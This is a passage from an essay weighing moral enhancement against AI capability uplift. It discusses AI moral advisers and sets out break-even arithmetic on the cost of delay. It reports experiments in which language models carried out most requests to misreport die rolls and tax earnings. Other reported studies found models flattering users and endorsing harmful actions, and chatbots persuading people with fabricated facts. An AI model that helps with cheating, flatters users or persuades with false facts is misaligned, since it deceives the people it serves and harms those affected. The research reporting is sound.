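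### Disasters without malice

Better values wouldn't prevent every disaster either. Harris quotes the astronomer Martin Rees, who warned in *Our Final Century* that someone "merely incompetent rather than malign" could cause one. Rees later said that a connected world will include some foolish people, and that even one could be too many. Harris also cites the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. He argues that moral enhancement would leave such risks in place, whereas cognitive enhancement might reduce them by making people more alert and better at making decisions.

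Persson and Savulescu, who call moral enhancement necessary but not sufficient, can accept most of this. They could also question how much of the risk would remain after moral enhancement. Although some accidents happen because people don't understand what they are doing, others happen because nobody cared enough to check. For example, a laboratory head who worries about the families next door is more likely to replace a worn seal.

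More capability also does not necessarily mean fewer accidents, because even if everyone becomes more competent, more people may take up dangerous work. To use invented figures, suppose that 1,000 laboratories work with dangerous viruses and that each has a one in 10,000 chance of a serious leak every year. On average, there would be one leak every ten years. If AI assistance halves the risk at each laboratory but makes the work easy enough for 4,000 laboratories to do, there would be one every five years.

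AI assistance also differs from the enhancement Harris had in mind. A person who thinks better should notice more of their own mistakes, but a novice with an assistant can attempt work they couldn't attempt before without gaining the judgement to notice when it is going wrong. In the Active Site trial, some beginners chose the wrong materials because the models had given them bad advice. An assistant reduces the danger from incompetence if it warns people off or corrects them, and increases it if it helps them begin something they can't control.

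### What "keeping pace" could mean

Value improvement can keep pace with capability only if someone can measure both. Capability can be tested, though imperfectly. For example, the UK AI Security Institute could report which models broke into its simulated network. Nobody can measure by what percentage a country's values improved last year.

One obstacle is that people weigh moral qualities differently. Suppose Ana scores 8 out of 10 for altruism and 5 for justice, and Ben scores 5 for altruism and 8 for justice. If altruism counts for 70 per cent of the total, Ana leads by 7.1 to 5.9. If justice counts for 70 per cent, Ben leads by the same margin. Sparrow (2014), in *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement*, argues that any actual programme would have to favour some weightings over others. Cultures and religions may all value both qualities but disagree about how much of each a good person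 has, or how far duties to family come before duties to strangers.

What counts as better also depends on a person's role. Douglas observes that careful legal reasoning may be the best motive for a judge, and love the best motive for a parent. Sparrow describes a judge who acquits an obviously guilty defendant out of empathy, and a parent who neglects a child out of concern for justice towards strangers. Scoring empathy the same way in every role would raise the judge's score for her mistake.

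One response is to assess how people reach their moral judgements instead of what they conclude. Schaefer and Savulescu (2016), in *Procedural Moral Enhancement*, propose to make judges, officials and members of ethics committees more reliable by improving particular factors in their moral reasoning. People who disagree about the answers might still agree that someone reasons better after learning to spot a contradiction. This is probably the most promising basis for a general measure, but it measures only judgement, and a person who judges well could still fail to act on that judgement or act against it.

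An average score could also be misleading. If a programme improved the values of almost everyone except would-be killers, the average would rise and a government could announce that values were keeping pace with capability, even though the danger had not changed.

The earlier arithmetic of willing people offers a more exact meaning. If N people have the means to kill millions, each is willing with chance p, and a willing person succeeds with chance q, then:

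expected successful attacks = N × p × q

Values keep pace, in this sense, if p falls fast enough to stop the total from rising. If AI assistance gives ten times as many people the means and makes each attempt ten times more likely to succeed, p has to fall to a hundredth of its previous level. We can apply this standard without agreeing on whether Ana is better than Ben. But nobody knows p, and a survey probably couldn't measure it, since people who intend mass murder have good reason to lie.

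Carter and Gordon raise this difficulty when they ask Persson and Savulescu how much pursuit of moral enhancement is enough. One answer they consider is that cognitive enhancement might go ahead if large, well-funded projects produced moral enhancements at least as effective as the cognitive enhancement was dangerous. That would again require a common measure of effectiveness and danger. A government could more easily check how much money developers spend on value improvement, but spending is not evidence of success.

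### Ranking people, and setting a minimum

Even a good measure of values would have drawbacks. Sparrow expects moral enhancement to work better on some people than on others, which might widen the gap between the most and least moral. Scientists able to enhance people's morals could presumably also tell who had improved most, and it would then be tempting to give those people more political power, as Plato did with the Guardians of his ideal state. Sparrow thinks that some theories of democracy offer little basis for objecting. If the point of voting is to reach the right answer, people who are more often right about moral questions seem to deserve more influence. Ram-Tiktin, in *The Possible Effects of Moral Bioenhancement on Political Privileges and Fair Equality*, rejects the conclusion that moral enhancement might justify such privileges.

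Sparrow worries more about a false ranking than a true one. Astronomers kept seeing canals on Mars for years because they expected to find them, and a claim to moral superiority is even harder to disprove, since people disagree about what would count against it. Rulers who already think they deserve power could use such a science to justify keeping it. Sparrow also asks why anyone who believes humanity can't be trusted with its existing technology would trust governments with this one.

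His worry applies directly to waiting. If those ranked morally better received powerful AI systems first, the ranking would give them an advantage over everyone else without any change to voting rights. Whoever did the ranking would decide who got that advantage, and a company or government in that role would have an interest in the result.

A minimum standard avoids much of this. Sparrow accepts that almost everyone condemns murder, rape and torture, and that making people less likely to take part in them could count as moral enhancement without much controversy. Ana and Ben can both meet the standard "would not help to kill large numbers of people", whichever of them is better. Very few people would fail it, so it creates no moral elite.

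This standard is less open to dispute than a general scale, which is disputed at almost every point, but it still has a few hard cases and one large omission. One hard case is a scientist who designs nuclear weapons for her government. She is helping to prepare for mass killing, but her fellow citizens may regard her as a patriot, and whoever set the standard would have to decide whether she meets it. The omission is that the standard does nothing about the widespread selfishness that worsens climate change.

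So a threshold for the dangerous few is easier to define than a general scale, but measuring who falls below it may be no easier. Researchers can check a test of mathematical ability against high scorers' later exam results. A test of dangerousness has few outcomes to be checked against, because very few people ever attempt mass murder and most of those who would be willing have never had the means. If everyone passed, that might mean nobody was dangerous, or only that the dangerous people had worked out which answers to give.

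## What AI assistants do to their users' values and conduct

If AI assistants made their users better people as well as more capable, there would be less reason to delay capability uplift. Developers could provide both together, and nobody would need a test of who is dangerous. Philosophers have designed AI moral advisers to help people reason or act better morally. Ordinary chat assistants may also be changing how people behave, and psychologists have begun to measure their effects on honesty, apologies, opinions and giving.

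### An adviser that applies the user's values

Savulescu, who together with Persson argued for moral enhancement by biological means, has also proposed using software. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, start with small moral failures. Someone who cares about the environment drops a cup in the wrong bin because she can't tell whether it is recyclable. A shopper who worries about hens picks eggs by the picture on the box. Both already have good values but fall short of them for lack of time and information.

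The adviser would make up for that lack. Its user states her moral principles, answers questions that let the software infer them, or chooses a ready-made set, such as a Catholic or a utilitarian one. The adviser then gathers the relevant facts and ranks her options by how well they fit those principles. Giubilini and Savulescu model it on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact, has no stake in the outcome and is always consistent. Unlike Firth's observer, who would give everyone the same answer, the adviser tells each user only what follows from her own principles.

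A dilemma from Jean-Paul Sartre shows what this could achieve. During the German occupation of France, a young man had to choose between leaving to join the Free French forces and staying with his mother, who lived only for him. Suppose he tells the adviser that, out of 100 points, joining the fight deserves 55 and looking after his mother 45. If he is certain to reach the army, leaving scores 55 and staying scores 45. But the adviser might discover that only half of those who try to get out of France succeed. Since he gives up looking after his mother whether or not he reaches the army, leaving is then worth 0.5 × 55 = 27.5 points, and the adviser recommends staying.

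The adviser has told him a fact that matters by his own standards, but it can't tell him whether 55 and 45 were the right weights, which was what he was agonising over. Giubilini and Savulescu reply that surprising advice can make people rethink their principles. In their example, a would-be utilitarian whose adviser tells him to give away half his income might settle for a third, or decide that utilitarianism demands too much. Likewise, if the young man is disappointed to read that he should stay, he may realise that he cares more about the fight than he had admitted, though he might have learned the same thing by tossing a coin.

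### An assistant that asks questions

Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, doubts that many users would rethink anything with an AI adviser that bases its recommendations on the values they enter. They only have to accept or reject each recommendation and don't need to understand how it follows from those values, so without the adviser they would probably decide as they did before. Lara also expects people to be even less willing to change their values when a supposedly reliable computer has endorsed decisions based on them.

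He and Jan Deckers propose an assistant that questions its users instead, as Socrates did. The user offers a tentative answer, and the assistant looks for weaknesses in it until the user defends or revises it. The assistant checks whether the user has the facts right, uses words precisely and reasons logically, and explains what the main ethical theories imply. It also warns users who are too tired or hungry to decide well, and can use virtual reality to put them in another person's position.

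Sartre's young man might tell this assistant that he has to go because only a coward would stay. The assistant could ask whether he would call a neighbour a coward for staying with a sick child. If he wouldn't, he needs a better reason or a different conclusion. It could also ask how likely he is to get out of France, which would raise the same fact as before but let him decide what follows from it. A simulation might let him spend an afternoon as his mother, alone in the flat. He could still be just as torn afterwards, but Lara would see a benefit if he had become better at examining his reasons, because he would keep that skill for later decisions.

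Other researchers share Lara's preference for questions. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes a view among scholars that such systems should help users reflect rather than act as moral authorities. But Lara concedes that the questioning will often be unpleasant, and that only people who believe to some extent that an unexamined life is not worth living will be willing to take part.

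### Serving bad values faithfully

Giubilini and Savulescu acknowledge that their proposed software adviser would improve nothing if it faithfully applied bad values. They note that it would work as well for a psychopath as for a saint. They would therefore have a panel of moral experts build in "moral filters" so that the adviser never gave advice on killing or stealing. They argue that liberal societies already impose a few such rules on everyone, including people who disagree with the rules.

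Filters make the adviser safer without making its user any better. Someone who asks how to rob a neighbour and gets no answer still wants to rob the neighbour. Filters therefore restrain the system, as refusals do in an ordinary assistant. Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Ethical Alignment* that anyone who decides which principles to exclude is taking a moral position, so filters also bring back the disagreement that user-supplied values were supposed to avoid.

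A simple filter can also hinder good people. If the adviser is barred from recommending killing, it may be unable to tell Sartre's young man to join an army, whatever weights he gives the adviser. Giubilini and Savulescu accept that their adviser would be unreliable when killing is justified. They think such cases are very rare, but such cases are much more common in an occupied country.

Lara's assistant would take no side on which values are right. He expects its demands for sound facts, clear concepts and consistency to rule out many popular moral views, which is plausible for prejudices that rest on false beliefs. But someone who cares only about his own gain can have his facts right and be consistent. The training might even help him, because Lara wants the assistant to stay neutral and so to teach only cognitive empathy. This means understanding how other people think and feel without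 necessarily wanting to help them, a skill that is also useful for committing fraud.

### The criticism from moral psychology

Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, argue that Giubilini and Savulescu's design misunderstands how people hold values. People work out what matters to them as situations arise, rather than carrying a stable list of principles that they could enter into a machine. Their judgements depend on things like how someone describes the case and whether the harm involves physical contact. A user is never free of these influences, so she can never enter her "true" values. A shocking event, such as seeing the video of George Floyd's murder, may also change what she cares about and leave the adviser with an outdated list.

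This part of the criticism applies less to present-day assistants, which don't need a fixed list and can ask about a user's values in each conversation. Liu and colleagues' point about how people react to advice applies to any adviser. They draw on Sartre, who observed that if the young man consults a priest, he has already half chosen the answer by choosing whom to ask. Deciding whether to trust an adviser is itself a moral judgement, and the biases the adviser is meant to correct can distort it.

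People tend to accept claims that suit their existing views and find fault with the rest, so Liu and colleagues expect them to follow moral advice they like and ignore advice they don't. That would reduce the adviser to "self-reinforcing cheerleading". An adviser that learned from these reactions could make its users worse, because it would increasingly tell them what they already wanted to hear. Advice also doesn't give people any motivation to follow it. Liu and colleagues see more promise in a narrow adviser for doctors, who already share a short list of ethical principles and often have to decide quickly.

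### How models score as moral assistants

Galatolo and colleagues tested 18 open-weight models on the reasoning a moral assistant would need. In one scenario, a doctor learns that a terminally ill patient wants help to die. The model has to turn an abstract value, such as the sanctity of life, into a rule for this case, then judge whether a particular action breaks the rule. It also grades other examples of such reasoning, and the researchers compared its grades with human judges' grades.

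The best model, Qwen 2.5-32B, scored 62.2 out of 100, and the worst, a small Llama model, scored 24.5. Nearly all the models were better at applying a rule than at deriving one from a value. When the best model wrote its own reasoning, 97 per cent of its applications passed but only 70 per cent of its derivations did. These percentages are rough because they come from an automatic grader, whose verdicts matched those of human judges only about three-quarters of the time in tests.

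The scores are also a poor guide to the leading assistants of December 2026, because Galatolo and colleagues published them in August 2025 and left out closed models and models trained to reason at length. Others have begun to build dedicated moral advisers. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes one that combines several language models. But a model can reason well about a doctor's dilemma without making any doctor behave better, so evidence about its effect on conduct has to come from experiments with people.

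### Honesty when people delegate

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on cheating. Participants privately rolled a die ten times and received one cent for each 1 they reported, two cents for each 2 and so on, so they could earn more by lying. In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or have a machine do it, and also randomly assigned how they instructed the machine. The second study had 801 participants, and about half of those offered a machine chose to use it. The share of honest participants was almost the same in both studies.

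| How participants reported their rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues think that people dislike seeing themselves as cheats, and that a vague instruction lets them profit from a lie they never have to spell out. The dial gave people with ordinary values an easier way to act against them, and nothing suggests that it made those values worse. The stakes were at most 60 cents for ten rolls, so we can't infer from the figures how many people would cheat for larger sums. The results are still a reason to be wary of systems that accept a goal such as "increase sales" and choose the methods themselves.

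Chat assistants take written instructions, and these produced less cheating than the dial. In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions for both a human agent and a machine. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those for people and those for machines. In a second task, participants declared earnings for a tax that went to the Red Cross. Across this and the die task, human agents carried out roughly 25 to 40 per cent of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. But four language models carried out about 95 per cent of such requests in the die task and 60 per cent in the tax task.

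Warnings reduced the models' compliance but usually did not end it. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the user's instructions. A developer can't write such a ban for every possible task. The models tested (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. The effect of the dial is more likely to persist, since it came from the participants and not from any model.

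The results also bear on more serious wrongdoing. People who want to do something dishonest on a large scale have often needed help, and some of those they asked would have refused. A compliant machine removes that obstacle. Lying about a die roll is far less serious than a massacre, but in both cases a person asked to help might refuse.

### Flattery and apologies

Liu and colleagues' prediction about cheerleading resembles what researchers now call sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with its users and flatter them too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's community had ruled against the writer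 in every case, but the models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of them. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes one of these posts, about someone who had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and faulted the park.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in the wrong in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a critical model, exchanging eight messages each. Those who talked to the flattering model rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right than those who talked to the critical one, and were about 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. In the imagined disputes, flattery lowered that willingness by 21 and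 28 per cent. When writing to the other person, 75 per cent of participants who had been criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had been flattered.

These differences don't show that flattering assistants make people less apologetic than they would be with no assistant. The experiments had no neutral group, because participants tended to take neutral replies as support. Some of the gap may therefore come from critical replies that made people more willing to apologise. That would be encouraging for moral advisers, since a short conversation with the right kind of assistant would then be able to improve what people intend to do.

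But participants rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the flattering model more and were about 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. Many described the model as objective or fair. They trusted a reply less when they believed it came from an AI system rather than a person, but it still influenced them. Developers who train models to please users in the short term may therefore unintentionally make this problem worse. The fault is in the training rather than the technology, so a developer willing to accept lower ratings could correct it.

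### Persuasion and giving

Moral advisers would have to change minds, and AI systems have become very good at that. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first of their four experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four former world champions, moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for weeks and could win up to £1,000.

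The advantage seems to come from the amount of information in the replies. The AI systems' replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters'. When the researchers made an AI system write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

In the last experiment, AI systems were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children. If only conduct counts, this is value improvement. But we can't tell from the experiment whether the donors came to care more about children or gave in to a skilled appeal. Sparrow's test is whether people act for the right reasons, so it matters whether the donors would have given as readily to a fraudulent charity that used the same software.

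Persuasion is therefore a capability like any other, and its effect on people's values depends on who directs it. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that short conversations with GPT-4 Turbo lowered belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 per cent on average. Hackenburg and colleagues cite other research in which AI talked people into conspiracy theories. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that a six-minute chat moved American voters' support for a candidate by nearly four points out of 100. The chatbots used fabricated facts as well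 as real ones, and persuading people with fabricated facts does not improve their judgement.

Some evidence suggests that people can protect themselves if they know what a system is trying to do. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested this on 60 British policy issues on which AI had proved persuasive. Telling participants that the chatbot intended to persuade them weakened its effect on every issue by an estimated two points or more. An honest moral adviser would have to give the same warning, and might lose some influence as a result.

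### How long effects last and whom they reach

Most of these experiments measured people immediately afterwards. Cheng and colleagues measured them after a single conversation, so their results don't show whether users who felt justified were still unwilling to apologise a few days later. The dishonesty experiments also recorded choices made in one sitting.

A few effects have lasted longer. The drop in conspiracy beliefs was still there after two months. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations about topics like housing and immigration made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days. Attempts to make them more confident had no such effect. This seems to conflict with the flattery experiments, where agreement made people surer of themselves. People may be easier to reassure about a quarrel with a friend than about a political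 view they already hold firmly.

Even a lasting change of opinion can leave a person's aims unchanged. Someone can abandon a false belief about a vaccine, or come to support a different housing policy, and still care about the same people as before. Of the persuasion experiments, only the one on donations tested whether participants later treated others better.

The people with the most harmful aims are the least likely to seek moral advice. Participants in the flattery experiments were willing to discuss their own quarrels, and Lara expects his assistant to attract only people who want to examine their lives. Someone who has decided to poison a relative would not want a Socratic conversation about it. Moral advisers could therefore do a great deal of good without reducing the danger of mass killing, just as a voluntary programme could if the few people willing to kill declined to take part.

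General-purpose assistants could reach some of these people, because a would-be poisoner may ask one for technical help. The assistant could then question the plan as well as refuse to help. The conspiracy experiments give some hope for people whose plans depend on a false belief, and for those who are still undecided. There is much less hope for someone who understands the facts and wants the harm, and such a person can also try another model. Assistants could also encourage harm. Cheng and colleagues found that models endorsed 47 per cent of the harmful actions that users described to them, such as forging a supervisor's signature. A flattering reply might similarly encourage a person who is drifting towards something worse.

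Nobody knows the net effect yet. Flattery may make some users less likely to apologize, and a well-run appeal may raise some donations, but researchers have measured these effects on different scales, in different people and mostly in staged conversations. We would also need to know how often each kind of conversation happens in ordinary use. In a better trial, researchers would give an assistant to a random half of the participants for a year, and ask families and colleagues how the participants had behaved. Even then, we would probably learn little about potential mass murderers, because they would be unlikely to take part.

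## What waiting costs and whether it can work

Researchers can't yet tell whether AI assistants make their users better or worse people, so a policy of waiting for better values might last a long time. Meanwhile, people would keep dying of causes the postponed capability might have prevented. Harris calls this the costs of delay and thinks it counts against Persson and Savulescu's argument even more than the impossibility of ensuring safety does.

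### Deaths that are easy to overlook

Harris draws on the historian Barrington Moore Jr., who thought it hypocritical to dwell on the deaths in a revolution while forgetting the unnecessary deaths the old order caused every year. The deaths from waiting are just as easy to forget. If someone used an AI assistant to start an epidemic, doctors could count the victims and investigators might find the conversation, but nobody could name the people who died because waiting delayed a vaccine by ten years.

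Harris's examples of benefits include antidotes to engineered diseases, better ways to limit climate change and methods of diverting asteroids. Some benefits would need years of research, but others would come at once, such as greater alertness in pilots, long-distance drivers and emergency medical staff. He also finds it ironic that Savulescu, who used to oppose delays in adopting new medicine, now argues for one, though Persson and Savulescu deny that they are arguing for a delay.

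Harris expects the wait to be very long, because people would first have to perfect moral enhancement, then extend it to everyone, and then watch long enough to learn whether attempts at mass killing had stopped. Preventable deaths would continue throughout. But he accepts that caution would be right if haste killed more people than delay.

### When waiting saves more lives than it costs

Let T be the length of the wait in years, and L the number of lives the postponed capability would have saved each year. Let D be the number of people a catastrophe would kill, and r the amount by which waiting reduces the chance of that catastrophe. Waiting saves more lives than it costs if:

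r × D > T × L

Suppose that the postponed capability would have prevented 1 million deaths in each year of a ten-year wait, and that the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people. The wait then leads to 10 million deaths, so r has to exceed 10 million divided by 8 billion, or 0.125 percentage points. Waiting would be worth it if it lowered the chance of catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent, but not if it lowered it only to 0.9 per cent. These figures are illustrative, as are the others in this section unless a source is named. About 60 million people die each year, so the example assumes that the capability would prevent one death in 60.

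The required cut depends heavily on how many people the catastrophe would kill. The table keeps the number of deaths from waiting fixed at 1 million a year.

| Deaths in the catastrophe | Cut needed for a 1-year wait | Cut needed for a 10-year wait | Cut needed for a 60-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.0125 points | 0.125 points | 0.75 points |
| 100 million | 1 point | 10 points | 60 points |
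| 10 million | 10 points | 100 points | Impossible |

If a catastrophe would kill 10 million people, a ten-year wait would save as many lives as it lost only if the catastrophe were certain without the wait and impossible after it. Persson and Savulescu's five claims concern harm to millions, and at that scale a general delay is very hard to justify. The case for it depends on the chance of something far worse. Delay is also easier to justify if fewer people have to wait. If vaccine researchers could have the new capability immediately and deaths from the delay fell to 100,000 a year, the ten-year wait would need to cut the risk of a catastrophe that killed everyone by only 0.0125 percentage points.

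Counting lives is crude, because a medicine that saves an old person usually adds fewer years than a catastrophe would take from a child. Suppose the delayed medicines would have given each patient ten more years, while the catastrophe would take an average of 40 years from everyone alive. Patients would then lose 100 million years of life during the ten-year wait, and the catastrophe would take 320 billion, so the required cut in risk drops from 0.125 to about 0.03 percentage points.

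Counting future generations lowers the required cut much further, because a catastrophe that ended humanity would also prevent all later births. If 800 billion people would otherwise have been born, a hundred times the present population, the cut needs to be only about 0.0012 percentage points, or one chance in 80,000. Philosophers disagree about whether it is a loss when people never come to exist, and the higher figure still applies for anyone who thinks it isn't. The lower figure applies only to extinction, since the survivors of a pandemic that killed half of humanity could still have descendants.

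Once future generations count, whether waiting lowers or raises the total risk of extinction matters far more than the size of the cut. Waiting could raise it. Fenton gives the example of climate change, which she thinks may become irreversible unless somebody intervenes dramatically and soon. Cognitive enhancement might produce scientists who could reverse the effects of carbon emissions, or economists who could persuade politicians to adopt cleaner energy. She argues that if people forgo enhancement, they may lose the survival that Persson and Savulescu want to protect.

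So r has to be a net figure. If waiting lowers the risk from malicious users by 0.2 points but raises the risk from climate change and natural pandemics by 0.1, the net cut is 0.1, just short of the 0.125 needed when only present lives count. If it raises those other risks by 0.3, waiting makes extinction more likely, and it looks worse the more weight future generations have. Persson and Savulescu's special weight for slight risks of catastrophe likewise favours waiting only if the catastrophes that waiting might prevent outweigh those it might cause.

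### What has to improve during the wait

The calculation also assumes that something makes the world safer before the wait ends. Suppose that a capability carries a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe every year that people have it. Ten years without it would avoid about one percentage point of risk, far more than the 0.125 needed, even if nobody's values changed. But the same reasoning would favour another ten years, and then another, so it is an argument for never having the capability. Anyone arguing for a temporary wait has to show that the yearly risk will be lower after it than it would be now.

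Nobody can promise that value improvement will work in time. If a programme has only a one in ten chance of doing so, it has to achieve ten times as much when it works as a programme that was certain to succeed. The cut needed for a ten-year wait then rises from 0.125 to 1.25 points, and for a 60-year wait from 0.75 to 7.5. Harris's three stages could easily take 60 years, and Persson and Savulescu accept that moral enhancement on the necessary scale is unlikely in the near future.

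### Fenton's dilemma

A further problem is that moral bioenhancement does not exist yet. Persson and Savulescu acknowledge that making people more altruistic or just with drugs, surgery or genetic changes would take much more research. Fenton argues that this leaves them with a dilemma, because continuing the research adds to the knowledge that a malicious minority could use to destroy humanity, while stopping it ends any hope of the moral bioenhancement that is supposed to save humanity.

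Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *The turn for ultimate harm*, accept that the research would increase the danger to humanity. As they told Harris, they would pursue both kinds of enhancement at once. This answers the charge of inconsistency, since a dangerous course can be sensible if there is no other way out. But their proposal then succeeds only if moral enhancement comes before catastrophe.

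Whether to speed up the search for effective moral enhancement depends on how much time that would save. Suppose ordinary science carries a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe a year and would take 60 years to produce effective moral enhancement. The total risk is about 6 per cent. If cognitive enhancement doubles the yearly risk and shortens the search to 40 years, the total rises to about 8 per cent. If it shortens the search to 25 years, the total falls to about 5 per cent. Cognitive enhancement that doubles the yearly risk therefore lowers the total risk only if it more than halves the wait, and Persson and Savulescu give no reason to expect it to save that much time.

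Vojin Rakić, a philosopher at the University of Belgrade, considers their defence against Fenton largely successful but thinks it leaves this part of her criticism unanswered. In *The current debate* (Rakić, 2012), he answers it by proposing to pursue cognitive and moral enhancement as a single project, which he abbreviates (C+M)E. Cognitive enhancement would not have to wait, but it would be acceptable only if it led to moral enhancement. In *The Choice Between Moral Enhancement and Ultimate Harm*, Rakić adds that people can only keep the probability of catastrophe as low as possible. It will never be zero, because a few psychopaths with the right weapons are enough to cause one.

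He counts adding iodine to salt as joint enhancement, because populations short of iodine score about 13 IQ points lower on average than others. He also thinks that healthy people who take antidepressants to improve their mood might qualify, because they seek their own well-being without harming anyone. He excludes students who take Ritalin to outdo their classmates.

In these examples, whether an enhancement is acceptable depends on the purpose of giving or taking it, but the danger comes from what people do with it afterwards. Iodised salt is worth having, yet it raises the intelligence of every child who eats it, including any who will later want to build a weapon. Rakić cites evidence that more intelligent people cooperate more in prisoner's dilemma experiments, games in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. Even if that holds for most people,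 it is weak evidence about the few who want to kill millions. An AI developer who followed his rule would have the same problem, because telling a vaccine researcher the toxic dose of an ingredient serves a moral purpose, but a poisoner can use the same answer.

Rakić also tries to solve what he calls the bootstrapping problem, which is that the people who need moral enhancement are the ones who have to use its techniques wisely. In *From Cognitive to Moral Enhancement* (Rakić, 2012), he proposes that these people promote only the cognitive enhancements that lead to moral enhancement. But he acknowledges that deciding which ones do so takes the same judgement that supposedly needs improving. He would keep the programme voluntary and reward participants with lower taxes, help with their children's schooling and better retirement benefits. These rewards might attract many people, but a person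 planning mass murder could refuse them or take them under false pretences.

Gordon and Ragonese restate Fenton's dilemma in terms of time. Harris had objected that waiting for moral enhancement delays cognitive enhancement. They add that this delay slows the research needed for moral enhancement, which makes the wait even longer. They call the result a "spinning wheel of delays". If moral enhancement would take 30 years with cognitively enhanced researchers and 60 without them, forbidding cognitive enhancement until moral enhancement arrives would delay both by 30 years, during which the danger from existing weapons would continue.

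Gordon and Ragonese propose giving cognitive enhancement first to researchers on moral enhancement. That would stop the wheel, but some of the losses Harris describes would remain. Research in other fields would still go more slowly, and Gordon and Ragonese say they see no clear way to remove all of these losses without bringing back the danger of giving cognitive enhancement to everybody. Their proposal therefore makes the break-even sum easier to satisfy, but the sum is still needed.

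### Whether the dilemma holds for AI

Fenton's dilemma arises because Persson and Savulescu want moral enhancement by biological means. She notes that people have made moral progress in other ways, such as through the international human rights movement. AI developers could also improve some users' conduct without making their systems more capable. For instance, training an existing assistant to flatter people less might make some users more willing to make up after a quarrel.

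The essayist Brian Tomasik suggests a useful way to think about this in Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013). He asks whether a given increase in economic output brings more wisdom when growth is fast or when it is slow. The same question applies to capability and values. Suppose that capability grows by c units a year and becomes dangerous when it has grown by K units. Values improve by w units a year through upbringing, laws and campaigns, and by another a units for each unit of capability, because new technology also helps people learn. By the time capability becomes dangerous, K/c years have passed and values have improved by:

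V = K × (w/c + a)

If all value improvement depends on new capability, w is zero and V is simply K × a. Slowing down then achieves nothing, because values slow down as much as capability does. This is close to Fenton's picture of moral bioenhancement. If w is above zero, slowing down helps. With K at 100, c at 10, w at 2 and a at 0.1, values have improved by 30 units when the danger arrives. Halving capability's growth rate raises that to 50. Nobody can really measure values in units, but the formula shows that a supporter of waiting has to believe people's values would keep improving even if capability did not.

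Tomasik gives a reason to believe it and a reason to doubt it. To support it, he imagines people in the Middle Ages developing technology so fast that they come close to building general AI. Their beliefs and institutions would also have improved quickly, but they would have missed the centuries of political and moral learning that actually took place. His reason for doubt is that present conditions are fairly good and could get worse, for example through a new cold war between the United States and China. In that case w would be negative, and a slower pace would leave people less ready when the danger came.

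So the dilemma is much weaker for AI than for bioenhancement, but speed is still a problem. Persson and Savulescu want biological means because they think traditional moral education probably isn't enough to prevent the destruction of life on Earth. The progress against racism that Harris describes took about a hundred years. If each year of waiting meant 1 million deaths, a wait that long would need to cut the risk of a catastrophe that killed everyone by 1.25 percentage points to make up for them. The improvement would also have to reach people who might use weapons of mass destruction, and a human rights campaign may never persuade them.

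### Speeding up wisdom instead

Differential progress can change the balance without a halt. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described a version they called differential intellectual progress. Tomasik quotes their definition, "prioritizing risk-reducing intellectual progress over risk-increasing intellectual progress". Applied to AI, it means that work on safety, including its philosophical problems, should advance faster than work on capability. In the formula, a halt lowers c, whereas differential progress can also raise w or a. Medical research could then continue, which would avoid many of the deaths that worry Harris.

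Tomasik would widen the effort beyond AI safety to include education that combines the humanities with science, public discussion of what kinds of future people want, and political institutions that help rivals cooperate. His priority is to reduce suffering, but he argues that people with many different values would benefit from a slower and more thoughtful race, because developers in a hurry build whatever will win.

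In *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion*, Leong makes the more ambitious proposal that AI developers aim for a spiral of increasing wisdom, probably among groups of people and AI systems working together. This would resemble an intelligence explosion, in which an AI system improves itself over and over until it is far more capable than people. He suggests that wisdom might build on itself because wiser people are better at telling good advice from bad and at spotting assumptions they should question.

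Leong expects tools for wisdom to be safer than tools for capability for several reasons. They might not need the most powerful models, since the wisest people are not always the cleverest. Reckless and malicious people would be less likely to want them or know what to do with them. If such people did use them, they might even come to see their own foolishness. He thinks capability favours reckless people because they can race ahead while responsible people are still working out how to act.

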